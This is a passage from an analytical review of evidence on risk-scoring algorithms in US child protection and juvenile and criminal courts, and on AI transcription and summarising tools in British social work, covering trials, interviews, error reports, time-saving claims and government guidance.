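The county left teams free to ignore the score, but the trial did not measure how free they felt to do so. We don't know, for example, whether a junior social worker found it harder to argue against an investigation after the supervisor had read out a score of 19. The teams' decisions show that they did not simply follow the score, but we can't tell from them who spoke up or kept quiet.

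The researchers checked whether the effect of the score changed during the trial and found no sign that staff were learning from it, but they did not test how well staff could judge a family without the score. Because the score was unavailable for many families, staff also regularly made decisions without it, which may have protected the skills that Bainbridge and Gillingham feared people would lose.

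That practice largely ended on 30 March 2022, when the county made the score available for all incoming reports. This left no group without scores for comparison, so the trial could not show whether the benefits lasted once staff used the tool every day.

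## Small and fading effects in other US counties

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied longer everyday use of a similar tool, following it for almost two years in another large western county. Staff there were also free to ignore the score. The researchers report that the tool modestly changed which families the county investigated, and that this effect faded even as staff consulted the tool more often.

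### Morning and afternoon sessions

The county introduced the tool on 16 December 2021. Each screening team has a supervisor or administrator and up to three caseworkers, and discusses up to four referrals an hour. The team can screen a referral out, send it for a formal investigation or choose a lighter assessment, which requires no formal finding about the allegation. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20, a risk category and a colour from green to red. Like the score in the Colorado trial, this score draws mainly on the family's history with child protection and leaves out the new allegation.

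Some teams met in the morning and others in the afternoon, but because of a technical limitation in the county's case management system, only the morning teams could see the score. This gave the researchers something close to an experiment. They obtained 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one referral. They report that access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals but had no effect on high-risk ones. They also report that teams with access sent more of their screened-in families to the lighter assessment.

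The table shows the estimated change in the share of children screened in, calculated from the paper's most detailed models. These adjust for factors including the supervisor, the date and the type of report.

| Risk category | When a team used the tool (6,845 records) | When the tool was available (22,792 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Low | −9.1 points | −4.0 points |
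| Medium | −8.6 points | −2.2 points |
| High | −4.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Very high | −1.7 points | +1.6 points |

Both columns show fewer low-risk children screened in, but their results differ for high-risk children. Supervisors chose when to use the tool and may have chosen unusual cases, so the second column is closer to a fair test. In that column, the difference between the high and very low categories is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, which doesn't fit the conclusion that the tool had no effect on high-risk referrals. Both columns are based on far fewer than 129,479 records.

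### A comparison with half the figures missing

Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Here it would mean measuring how morning sessions changed after December 2021 and subtracting the change in afternoon sessions. This would remove any lasting difference between the sessions, and the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as the end of pandemic restrictions.

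A difference-in-differences estimate requires screening rates for morning and afternoon sessions, both before and after the tool arrived. The researchers had only the later rates, because the timestamps from the earlier period were too unreliable to separate the two sessions. They give the equation for the estimate, but write in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps made it impossible to calculate.

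The missing figures from before the tool arrived could reverse the result. Afterwards, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a gap of 11 points. If the earlier gap was 15 points, the tool would seem to have reduced screening in by 4 points, but if it was 7, the tool would seem to have increased it by 4. The average risk score was the same in both sessions, but afternoon teams saw more children with very high or very low scores, so the sessions were not interchangeable.

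Some of the results also contradict each other. In one of two unadjusted comparisons, teams screened in 46 per cent of children when they had used the tool and 39 per cent when they had not. In the other, the share was 6 percentage points lower when they had used it. One table shows that children were less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool, and another shows that they were more likely. The samples differ, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them.

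The evidence for the claim about the lighter assessment is no stronger. In the most detailed model, the share of very-low-risk children sent to the lighter assessment was 8 percentage points lower in teams that used the tool, and the share sent to a formal investigation was 6 points higher.

Because of these problems, the study can't establish how the tool affected any particular group of families. It is better evidence that the tool did not greatly change screening, since the overall share of referrals screened in showed no obvious change when the tool was introduced.

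In a separate test, which did not require knowing which session a team had met in, the researchers compared referrals just above and just below the points where the display changed colour. Families on either side had almost the same predicted risk, so any sudden jump in decisions probably came from the label. Most colour changes made no difference, but teams screened in more referrals and ordered more formal investigations when the display changed from orange to red. Teams unexpectedly screened in fewer referrals when the label changed from "very low" to "low", though a few such results can arise by chance.

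Vaithianathan, who helped to build Allegheny's tool, may also have an interest in this one. The paper does not identify the tool's developer, but the tool closely resembles one that Vaithianathan's research centre helped to develop for Douglas County, Colorado. Both use the same statistical method and 460 predictors to predict the same outcome. Such an interest would be a reason for caution about the paper's favourable conclusions, such as the claim that the tool made decisions more accurate. It would not cast doubt on the finding that the tool's effects were modest, because a developer has little reason to play them down.

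### Why the effect might have faded

Haim and Vaithianathan report that most of the effect came in the early months. They give no estimates for separate periods, so readers can't check how fast the effect faded or whether the change was larger than chance would produce. Recorded use of the tool rose over the same period, which surprised them because their conversations with staff had suggested the opposite.

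They suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's predictions or begun to disregard them. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting changed after the pandemic. Staff could be disregarding the predictions even as use of the tool rises, because a supervisor can open a screen and read out a number without anyone considering it, much as Bainbridge's plant operators wrote numbers in their logs without thinking about them.

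The tool could appear ineffective if staff had learned from its predictions. Caseworkers signed up for sessions that suited their timetables, so the same person could see scores in one session and work without them in another. Anyone who had learned from the scores to take a long history more seriously would do so in both sessions, and the difference between them would shrink. The researchers doubt that staff used the tool often enough to learn this way, which is hard to reconcile with their own suggestion that staff had absorbed its predictions.

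### The adherence dilemma

Haim and Vaithianathan call the general problem an adherence dilemma. Staff may absorb or ignore an optional tool until it makes no difference. If the agency enforces the tool with a rule, it will affect decisions, but staff lose some of the discretion the agency had promised to preserve.

They suggest that agencies consider a rule like Allegheny's default, under which a team would investigate every family in the top two risk categories unless it recorded a reason not to. They are less worried about automation bias in this county because a group discusses every referral. They also argue that the score predicts removal better than the teams' decisions do. That is a weak argument for such a rule, because the teams were deciding whether the current allegation met the legal threshold for a response, and the model does not use the allegation.

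An agency that wants decisions to follow the score faces this dilemma, but it is less serious if a tool can help in other ways. In the Colorado trial, an optional score appeared to reduce injuries without making staff more likely to investigate high-scoring families. Haim and Vaithianathan would probably have missed such a benefit with their measures of screening.

Baron and colleagues found in Northampton County that an optional score can also change decisions directly, but their trial was too short to show whether the effect would have faded.

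A rule does not guarantee a lasting effect either. Allegheny had a default from the start, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found an improvement in the county that was largest at first and then partly faded.

### A score at the end of the meeting

Recordings from Douglas County show how staff can use a tool as instructed without letting it change many decisions. The county began a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman first reported the results in 2022.

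Researchers found that teams spent slightly less time on each referral and that investigation rates changed somewhat. Allegheny County DHS puts the time saved at about 5 per cent. Recorded discussions in the county averaged 12 minutes, so this would be a little over half a minute per referral. In a typical meeting of five referrals, it would save about three minutes, which is too little time for another home visit.

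The trial could not show whether children were safer. *Better Together* attributes this to pandemic disruption and to the way the county assigned access to the score. Serious outcomes are also rare, so a trial needs many children to detect a change in them. If 2 per cent of children would otherwise be removed from home, a trial would need about 17,000 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1.6 per cent. The lack of a clear effect on later outcomes is therefore very weak evidence about whether the tool helped.

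In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of the trial's meetings, covering 207 referrals. Teams could see a score for only some of these referrals. They found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's unexplained cuts again, and the team reversed its decision. The other case was an allegation of sexual abuse with a score of 20.

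When a score agreed with the team's decision, staff treated it as confirmation and did not question it. When it disagreed, they usually looked for a fault in the tool, saying that it put too much weight on old reports or did not account for help a family was already getting. These criticisms were often fair, since the model did not include the new allegation. But criticising the tool only when it disagreed with them also meant that their own mistakes went unexamined. Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

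These recordings are better evidence of how staff respond to a score than interviews are, because they don't rely on memory. But staff knew they were on camera, and the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced. The researchers found no association between scores and decisions, though with so few referrals they could easily have missed a modest one.

The score may have had so little influence because of when teams saw it. The county told teams to finish their discussion and reach a view before looking at the score, much as Green recommends. This protects independent judgement, but the score then comes too late to guide the discussion. In the other Colorado trial, teams saw the score after hearing the caller's account and then discussed the case. If the main benefit of a score is helping staff decide what to discuss, showing it last may remove most of that benefit. The counties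 also differed in other ways, so only a trial that varied the timing could show whether timing explains the difference.

### Scores during an investigation

Other agencies use risk scores after they have screened a family in, when an investigator is deciding whether maltreatment occurred. The most common of these tools, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, estimates the chance that a child will have another confirmed case of maltreatment within 12 months. If the chance is above 50 per cent, the caseworker usually reviews the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviews the file independently. The agency can therefore require staff to look again without requiring a particular decision, which avoids part of the adherence dilemma.

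According to Haim and Vaithianathan, a 2022 study of this tool by Parker and colleagues found that interventions with poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities narrowed in other counties of the same state.

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) uses records of more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states, matching similar cases from before and after each county adopted a tool. Confirmed maltreatment fell by only about 1 per cent on average, but the effect varied between counties and between groups of children. Confirmations became less common among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children and more common among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. They did not change significantly among white children.

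The tools did not reduce the chance that a child would have another confirmed case later, although preventing such cases was one of their purposes. However, if a tool leads an agency to watch high-risk families more closely, staff may confirm maltreatment they would previously have missed, which could hide a real improvement. The fall among low-risk children is also ambiguous, because it could mean fewer mistaken findings or more missed abuse.

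*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American counties that adopted screening tools, raises the opposite concern to Haim and Vaithianathan's. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15 per cent and the average investigation took a week longer, although the number of investigations did not rise. The paper proposes that screeners under pressure defer to the score instead of analysing the case, and so send investigators to the wrong families.

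County records can show that fewer investigations confirmed maltreatment, but not that screeners deferred to the scores. Observers in Allegheny and Douglas counties often saw staff disagree with scores. A policy change around the same time, such as a demand for stronger evidence, could also have lowered confirmations. Deference is possible, particularly where screeners work alone or face a default, but establishing it would require evidence from inside the offices.

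### Judges with risk scores

Courts have a longer record of giving scores to professionals with wide discretion. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if an algorithm replaced judges in deciding which New York defendants to release before trial, it could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42 per cent without increasing crime.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail but left the decision to them. Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants released rose only slightly, and that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial also increased. Eiermann quotes Stevenson's conclusion that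 the expected gains in efficiency "did not occur".

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences, and those with low scores received shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

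Part of the reason was that judges considered more than the risk of reoffending, which the score measured. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raised a defendant's score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gave a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score implied may have understood the risk but thought the defendant less to blame. Researchers who count every such departure as an error will overestimate how much a score can improve decisions. The same caution applies to child protection, where a team may screen out a high-scoring family because another service is already helping.

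## AI transcription tools in British social work

Councils have bought AI transcription tools as administrative help. Unlike a risk score, which gives staff a number they can accept or dispute, these tools usually make no recommendation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI affects society, found 85 local authorities using them for social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 authorities in England have piloted one product, Magic Notes.

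### From a conversation to a draft

The social worker asks for consent and starts a recording on a phone or laptop. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then summarises it and sorts the contents under the headings of a template, such as a care plan or a needs assessment. The social worker reads the draft, corrects it and pastes it into the council's case management system. Some tools can also draft recommendations, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

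With AI transcription, social workers can look at the family during a visit instead of a notepad. Afterwards, they spend less time entering information and more time checking the quality of what the AI has produced, according to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report published by the Department for Education. The report also warns that transcription works poorly with strong accents, technical language and less common languages, so some families' records will need more correction than others.

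CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on legal rights to social care, summarises the institute's finding that some social workers use only part of the process. Some record a meeting but write the report themselves. Others never record anyone and dictate their own notes into the tool later. Many social workers prefer to use it for meetings with other professionals, where consent and trust are less of a problem.

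### Why a summary is more than typing

Dumfries and Galloway's council uses the transcription tool Magic Notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, called the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist" in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. He said that the council does not use it to analyse data, but he also described hour-long supervision meetings after which it produces a list of actions. To make that list, which the social worker will probably work from, the tool has to separate firm commitments from passing suggestions, and a typist does not have to do that to type up a conversation.

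A social worker visits the hungry, bruised seven-year-old from the earlier examples and asks his mother about the bruise. She says he got it at football, stops, and then says she thinks it was football. Later she mentions that her former partner came round to fix the boiler. An AI-drafted summary might report that the mother attributed the bruise to football and has had help with repairs. Both statements are true, but they leave out her hesitation and the return of a violent man, possibly the most important thing she said, so a manager who was not at the visit would have little reason to worry.

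The draft is also limited to what the microphone picked up. The social worker has to remember to add anything else they noticed, such as an empty fridge or a child who went quiet when an adult came in. A well-organised draft can look complete without these observations. Social workers who dictate their own account after the visit avoid this problem because they choose what to say.

According to CASCAIDr, the institute warns that AI-drafted records can be biased in what they emphasise, which may affect court decisions. A social worker who checked such a record line by line might miss the bias, because each sentence could be true.

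Green's research on people's deference to automated advice mostly concerned scores and recommendations, so it may not apply to drafts. Drafts could be harder to resist, though, because a screener who sees a score of 19 knows it came from a model, while a draft assessment is written as if it were the social worker's own account.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Much of the British evidence on everyday use comes from *Scribe and Prejudice?*, which the institute published in February 2026. It draws on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, carried out between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees were social workers in adult and children's services with experience of the tools. The others were industry and university experts, and managers who bought or evaluated the tools.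 The interviews therefore probably under-represent social workers who refused to use the tools or quickly gave them up.

Most interviewees said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer turned on a laptop at weekends or late at night, and reports that another could see four times as many people a month. Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found that the tools made the job much more accessible.

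Staff also felt more present in meetings when they did not have to write. One social worker had previously managed little more than the contact with children that the law required. She used the time she saved to keep in touch with them in other ways, such as WhatsApp, and to ask about their day at school. A social worker who is typing an answer may miss how the person gave it, so a tool that takes the notes could improve social workers' judgement as well as the record.

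Recording can make a conversation worse too. Some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because it reminded them of police interviews. Social workers in adult services said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because being recorded could distress them.

The most serious error interviewees described was a draft that indicated suicidal thoughts when the person had not mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed it. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or what one social worker called "gibberish". One child's file included somebody talking about their cat. Bruff gave the example of a document that referred to the weather or a pet when it should have focused on parents' arguments that were distressing a child. Several interviewees thought the drafts too formal and academic, and one described the way her tool referred to children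 as "horrific".

These accounts show that such errors happen, but not how often. Bruff said it was difficult to tell, because councils evaluated the tools separately and mostly measured efficiency. A few councils had studied the tools in depth and involved people with experience of care, and others wanted to but could not afford it. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

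### Two minutes or an hour

Councils and suppliers rely on the social worker to catch the errors. Everyone the institute interviewed from industry described a human in the loop who reviews each draft, and social workers accepted this as part of their professional duty. But social workers disagreed about what reviewing a draft involves. Some checked it line by line, which took so long that they saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the system.

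Time savings are a misleading measure of success because social workers vary in how long they spend checking the AI's drafts. If a visit used to take 90 minutes to write up, a social worker who spends an hour checking the draft saves 30 minutes, and one who spends two minutes saves 88. In a pilot that measured only time, the second social worker's use of the tool would look almost three times as successful, even though that person is more likely to have left an invented symptom in the file.

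Omissions are also harder to spot than invented details such as a reference to suicide, which would stand out to anyone who was at the meeting. Trials of similar tools in medicine have found occasional omissions, according to Meers and colleagues. A social worker who stopped taking notes in order to listen has only memory and the transcript to check the draft against, and memory may not help much after two more visits that afternoon.

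Social workers have an advantage in checking AI drafts because they took part in the conversation. But that advantage depends on checking soon after the visit, and busy social workers may let drafts pile up.

None of the people the institute interviewed reported that AI errors had reached the official record in their own cases, but several had seen what looked like such errors in colleagues' work. These answers are hard to reconcile unless careful checkers were more likely to be interviewed or some interviewees overestimated how well they checked.

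The report found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. They could face professional or legal consequences for a mistake that began in the software. Social workers can reasonably be held responsible for documents they sign, but they did not choose the tool, set the caseload or decide how much time to allow for checking. Making them solely responsible gives the council little reason to improve any of these. Green objected to blaming front-line staff for an algorithm's mistakes for the same reason.

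### Writing as part of the judgement

If social workers work out what they think by writing, they might lose some of that thinking when AI writes the draft, even if the draft has no errors. A social worker who has to explain in a paragraph why a child is unsafe may discover that the evidence is weak, or that two things the parents said cannot both be true. Meers and colleagues describe writing as central to social work because it is part of carrying out an assessment and forming a professional judgement. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study worried about losing their judgement and their voice. The Open University has raised a related concern that generative AI tends to standardise and simplify knowledge.

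A social worker who edits an AI-drafted assessment can miss gaps in the reasoning that they would have had to fill if they had written it themselves. A draft that moves smoothly from a mother's account to a conclusion about a child's safety may seem well reasoned because it reads well. Research in Practice reports concern about this among the people it consulted, especially for newly qualified staff, who may never have written an assessment unaided. Gillingham raised a similar concern about scored forms in Queensland.

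The reply is that paperwork was already taking time from the work it was supposed to record. A British Association of Social Workers (BASW) survey of 350 social workers, cited by Research in Practice, found that they worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers. Nearly a third spent no time on reflective practice (thinking through their cases and how they handled them), and another 42 per cent spent less than an hour a week on it. If writing produced as much thinking as its defenders suggest, social workers who spent most of the week on it might feel less short of time to reflect.

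Much of social workers' writing was never analysis. Lillis and colleagues (2020), cited by Meers and colleagues, estimated that at least 68 per cent of social workers' time went on text of some kind, including emails and data entry. Research in Practice says that case notes tend to be long and descriptive, although guidance recommends a short, analytical style. Social workers in England had also been copying text between siblings' records since the time of the Integrated Children's System, long before AI could do it.

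Both arguments can therefore be right about different parts of the record. A social worker probably learns little from typing out who attended a meeting, and more from explaining why a plan will keep a child safe. The staff who record a meeting but write their own report still do the explaining and less of the typing. They also save less time, so a manager who judges the tool by hours saved may discourage this practice.

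There is little direct evidence on how AI drafts affect judgement. Research in Practice cites Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. That fits the worry about writing, but less effort does not necessarily mean worse decisions, and the survey was not about social workers. Research in Practice also cites experiments with software developers, in which productivity rose most among the less experienced. If the same is true in social work, less experienced staff will have the strongest reason to rely on drafts, although they most need practice in writing their own.

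The University of Oxford plans to compare notes written by family doctors with notes drafted by AI. A similar study in social work could ask one group of social workers to write up a recorded visit and another to edit an AI draft of the same visit, then test what each group noticed and how well its members could defend their conclusions.

### What the time figures measure

Politicians and suppliers have made large claims for these tools. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said that AI could almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork. The makers of Magic Notes advertise that it will "transform social workers' productivity". More recently, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) included figures from a pilot in Swindon.

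| Where | Who supplied the figure | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Dumfries and Galloway, adult protection team | The council | Up to nine hours a week on average |
| Sandwell | The council | 63% of administrative time |
| Swindon, adult social care | The government, from the council's pilot | 63% of administrative time |
| 17 authorities in England and Scotland | Social workers interviewed by independent researchers | From a few minutes to half the time spent producing documents |

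The first three figures come from organisations that had chosen the tool or were promoting it. They may be accurate, but the government's announcement does not explain how Swindon measured the time, how many assessments it compared or whether the new times included checking. In Dumfries and Galloway, the pilot team had many vacancies, and Morgan chose that team partly because he wanted to make an immediate difference. Teams under less pressure might not save as much time.

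In Swindon, the time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half. This is a 63 per cent reduction, so the headline figure of 63 per cent may describe only this task and not administration as a whole. The average assessment conversation also became shorter, falling from an hour and a half to 30 minutes.

One of the three and a half hours saved on each assessment came from shortening the conversation with the person who needed care, which the department presents as another success. Some of that hour may have been spent in silence while the social worker typed. Morgan reported staff estimates that manual recording had taken up 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings. The conversations were shortened by more than that, by two thirds, which suggests that they changed in some other way too. The figures do not show whether people had less chance to explain what they needed.

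Medical research gives some independent support for the claim that the tools save time. Meers and colleagues report that clinicians in a study by Balloch and colleagues (2024) spent significantly less time on documentation when they used such a tool, but the time they spent with patients did not change. A hospital or surgery is different from a family's home, but the result suggests that social workers who save time on notes may not spend it with the people the notes are about.

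### Where the saved time goes

Ministers expect social workers who save time by using AI transcription to spend it with families. Research in Practice thinks any time saved is likely to shorten working weeks instead, because social workers already work well beyond their contracted hours.

Before Dumfries and Galloway Council bought the tool, it found that its children and families staff were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for. If the tool saved them nine hours a week, the most that the adult protection pilot reported, they could stop working unpaid overtime but would have no extra time for visits. Families could still benefit, because exhausted social workers make mistakes and leave, and children then have to get to know someone new.

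Morgan said that the council did not buy the tool to save money and would not use it to increase caseloads. The council trained 1,100 staff but let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. It plans to repeat its time-use study after a full year. The repeat study will be more informative than the pilot if it also covers staff who do not use the tool.

Morgan said that some other areas had seen the saved time as a chance to give social workers more cases. One manager told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they wanted to test whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. More visits would help families on a waiting list, but each visit also brings phone calls, decisions and another draft to check, and a social worker with twice as many visits has less time for all of them. These individual accounts do not establish that caseloads have risen where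 councils use AI, but they are consistent with the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations turn any improvement into more work.

Worcestershire County Council could use the time saved by AI transcription to employ fewer people. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported in November that the council was consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time roles in children's and adult social care, with AI taking on administrative work. Social workers would use Beam Notes, a transcription tool that could free 20 to 30 per cent of their time. The council faces a £98 million gap in next year's budget and plans to cut about 100 jobs in all.

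The trade union Unison said the roles were "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader, Adam Kent, replied that AI was a way to transform services, not to remove staff, and would improve productivity and accuracy. The two positions are hard to compare without knowing what the 22 people do. The tool could replace much of their work if they mostly type up minutes, but if they also chase a school for attendance records or notice that a worried parent has rung three times, somebody else will have to do that.

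If all the work of the 22 roles passed to social workers, and each full-time social worker saved 20 per cent of the working week, it would take the time saved by roughly 110 of them to cover it. At 30 per cent, it would take the time saved by about 73. Families would get more time only from savings beyond that. These rough figures are too high if the software does some of the 22 people's work itself, and too low if the promised savings do not appear.

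The promised time savings are also ambitious. In the BASW survey, computer work and paperwork took up about 65 per cent of the week. To free the promised 20 to 30 per cent of the week, a tool would have to cut that work by between a third and a half. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study saved that much time on documents, but documents are only part of social workers' computer work.

Dumfries and Galloway was similarly short of money but made a different decision. Its managers first wanted to hire more administrative staff to relieve social workers, but they could have paid for this only by cutting front-line posts, so they bought the tool instead. The same software could therefore add to a council's administrative support or replace it, and a trial that measures how quickly staff finish a report cannot show which will happen.

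### Guidance and professional bodies

The British Association of Social Workers' (BASW) guidance on generative AI, the first such practice guidance in England, said that employers should use the technology to make room for relationships with people and not to justify redundancies or higher caseloads, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. BASW also asked regulators and employers for clear rules. It represents social workers, so it has an interest in protecting their jobs, and its guidance does not bind councils.

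The rules on AI transcription tools differ from one meeting to the next. Some councils ban the tools in statutory work, such as child protection enquiries, while others allow them if the person consents and the social worker reviews the draft. Some police forces do not permit AI transcription in meetings about children because they doubt its accuracy. In healthcare, regulators treat some of these tools as medical devices, and the health service may not allow the one a social worker uses. At a child protection conference with police officers and doctors, the social worker may have to work out on the spot whether the tool can be used.

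On 20 November 2026, three days after the report from Worcestershire, the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), guidance written jointly by the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care. It covers children's and adult services in England and comes with a short guide for practitioners. The guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and the government says it should make councils' use of AI more consistent. It is non-statutory, so it has less force than the statutory guidance that sets time limits for assessments. The Department for Education describes it as a foundation and expects to add to it.

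Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This partly answers the complaint that individual social workers carry all the risk. It would have more practical effect if councils set aside time for checking and looked for errors in finished records themselves. Dumfries and Galloway already asks first-line managers to do an extra check, partly to make sure that records do not read as if AI wrote them. A manager who was not at the meeting can notice impersonal language but will find it much harder to spot an invented fact.

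Besides guidance, the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for larger pilots, a national centre to collect evidence on AI in public services, public registers of the tools in use and a way of identifying AI-drafted records. Knowing which records AI had drafted would help a judge decide how much weight to give a social worker's notes of what a parent said.

*Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, research for the profession's regulator in England, Social Work England, found that many providers could not afford AI applications designed for social work and that awareness of bias was low. Scotland's regulator, the Scottish Social Services Council, has issued guidance on responsible use of AI, and the Welsh regulator, Social Care Wales, published its *AI Guide for social care in Wales* in 2025.

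### What carers thought was fair

Meers and colleagues ran an experiment to test what carers in England would accept. They recruited the carers through an online panel and analysed responses from 1,102, about half of whom cared for someone who had been through a social care needs assessment. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful when a social worker visits. In the first, the social worker typed notes on a laptop. In the second, an AI tool recorded and summarised the conversation, and the social worker reviewed and corrected the summary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

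The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed, so a negative number means that more people disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
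| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

Carers thought the checked AI summary was about as good as typed notes for reaching a fair decision. It scored slightly higher on the first two rows, but the average ratings were almost identical. They had more doubts about privacy and about whether the process treated Alex as a person. This counts against some councils' claim that the tools make conversations more human, although a written scenario cannot convey what it is like to talk to someone who is not typing.

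The unchecked summary did much worse on almost everything. In the version carers found acceptable, the social worker made sure the summary was accurate. In practice, some social workers spend two minutes looking for obvious mistakes, which falls between the second version and the third. The experiment did not test how people would react to such a brief check.

Alex was also an adult asking for help. A parent under investigation has more reason to fear a recording, because the council could use it as evidence, but may also benefit more from an accurate account of what was said. The sample was not representative of the public, and the experiment did not include children.

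The researchers also used the carers' written comments to sort them into enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists who saw the tools as a necessary evil, and people who resisted the tools altogether. Most were cautious adopters, who wanted a person to check the output and a real opportunity to refuse. Those who resisted were a minority and tended to be older. Some did not mind AI elsewhere but objected to it in social care.
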